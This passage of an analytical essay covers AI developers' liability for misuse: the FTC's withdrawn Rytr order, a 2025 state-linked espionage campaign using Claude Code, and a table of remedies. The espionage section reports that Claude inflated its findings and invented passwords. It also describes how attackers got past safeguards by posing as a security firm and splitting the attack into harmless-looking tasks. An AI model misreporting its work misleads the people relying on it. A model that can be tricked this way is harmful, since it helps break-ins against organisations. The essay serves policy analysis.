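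### Why the FTC withdrew its Rytr order

The clearest official argument that a general-purpose tool's maker should not be held responsible for its users' deception comes from the FTC, in the case of Rytr, the company Ferguson defended in 2024. Rytr sold a package of more than 40 AI writing tools, including one that drafted customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC's commissioners voted three to two, along party lines, to accuse Rytr of giving its users the means to deceive consumers (Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*). Rytr settled, and that December an order banned it from offering any service for writing reviews. The FTC, by then under Ferguson, set the order aside in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025).

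According to the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, a supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive if it provides deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to deceive. The commissioners found that the case against Rytr fitted none of these situations. Rytr hadn't written any deceptive marketing, an honest customer could use the tool for a first draft, and the original complaint didn't identify any published false review.

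Ferguson (2024) warned in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the case against Rytr would apply equally to the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones. He compared Rytr's tool with Sony's Betamax video recorder. In 1984 the US Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for customers who copied television programmes illegally, because the recorder also had substantial lawful uses.

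But the FTC's original complaint alleged that Rytr's tool, unlike a pencil, made up facts. It added specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, so a customer who entered a product's name could receive an account of experiences nobody had had. Ferguson answered that an honest user could delete those details. The law firm Hogan Lovells also notes the allegation that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. Hardly anyone has honest opinions about that many products, so Rytr arguably had reason to know what those customers were doing. The FTC replied that the complaint had never alleged that Rytr knew anyone was publishing the reviews. That is a fair criticism of the agency's complaint, but a weaker defence of Rytr.

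The two sides disagree less than the party-line vote suggests. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it brought the case, had supported liability for a developer who "knew or should have known" that scammers would use its tool to impersonate tax officials. Lekas, of a software industry association, points out that Khan's example involved a tool designed for deception, unlike Rytr's. Khan and Ferguson both accepted that a supplier's knowledge matters, but they differed over how much a supplier can reasonably be expected to notice.

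The order's influence is limited. The White House had told the FTC to revisit orders that burdened AI innovation, so the decision reflects the administration's policy as well as its reading of the law. The decision also interprets only one federal statute and doesn't prevent states or injured people from suing under other laws. Ferguson's reasoning would be of little help to OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where the company had already investigated the user.

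### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that its AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each operation. The hackers got the model to comply by falsely claiming to work for a security firm and dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic detected the activity in September, closed the accounts, and warned the victims and the authorities.

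Nearly all of this information comes from Anthropic, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for them to check its claims. The report also made Claude look powerful and the company vigilant, though Anthropic admitted that Claude had exaggerated its findings and invented some of the passwords it claimed to have obtained.

The misuse framing fits this case best. People chose the targets, lied to get past the safeguards and wanted the result. Using software to do most of the work does not make them any less to blame. The loss-of-control framing adds little, because Claude was broadly doing what its users wanted, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

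Anthropic still bears some responsibility, because it sold an agent that could carry out most of a break-in and could be fooled by a false story. Anyone who sells such a tool should expect criminals to pose as security testers. But real testers make the same requests, and a model that refused them all would leave honest companies worse defended. Anthropic's monitoring counts in its favour, although it did not prevent the first break-ins.

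Both this case and Tumbler Ridge show that basing responsibility on what a company knew can discourage it from looking. If OpenAI had never looked at the shooter's account, nobody could accuse it of ignoring what it found there. American internet law once created a similar incentive. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for its users' posts, partly because it moderated them, and Congress responded the next year by protecting services that moderate. Judging a company by what it should have known reduces the problem, because a supplier that chose not to look can still be at fault.

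### Punishing users, restricting access, changing designs and limiting open release

If only the user is responsible, the obvious remedy is to punish the user. If the supplier shares responsibility, it may have to control who can use its system, change what the system does, or not release the model's weights publicly. The table applies these remedies to three of the cases.

| Remedy | Grok images | Tumbler Ridge | Espionage campaign |
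|---|---|---|---|
| Punish the user | Possible where police can identify the user | Impossible, because the shooter is dead | Unlikely if the hackers work for a foreign government |
| Restrict access | Limiting the tool to paying users reduces anonymity but still lets them abuse it | OpenAI banned the shooter, but she opened a second account | Closing accounts interrupts the attack, but the hackers can try another model |
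| Change the design | Blocking edits of real people prevents much of the harm | ChatGPT could refuse to discuss violent plans, though this might not have stopped the attack | Difficult, because security testers make similar requests |
| Limit open release | No direct effect, because the tool ran on the company's own servers | No direct effect, for the same reason | No direct effect here, but it could keep the next attackers from using a model that nobody monitors |

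Punishing people who misuse an AI system places the least burden on honest users, and it suits cases such as Grok's, where the wrongdoers are alive and may have left records of their requests. It makes no sense in Raine's case, where the user was also the victim.

Restricting a person's access works only if the company can recognise them when they come back. Doing so reliably would probably require identity checks, which would reduce honest users' privacy and might discourage people in distress from asking for help.

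Design changes affect all users, including people who would never be caught misusing the system. They make the most sense when harmful use is easy to separate from legitimate use. Few people have a good reason to undress a stranger in a photograph, so blocking this would affect few legitimate users. But blocking every discussion of suicide would also stop nurses, novelists and grieving relatives, and might cut off a person who needs to talk.

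Limiting open release has the widest effects. A developer can't monitor or recall downloaded copies, and users can often remove their safeguards, so the developer has to consider foreseeable misuse before releasing the model. But researchers, small companies and people defending their own networks also use open models, and they would lose access along with the criminals. That loss of access is easier to justify for a model that gives unusual help with weapons or hacking, the misuses that frontier laws single out, than for one that can write fake reviews, which almost any model can do.
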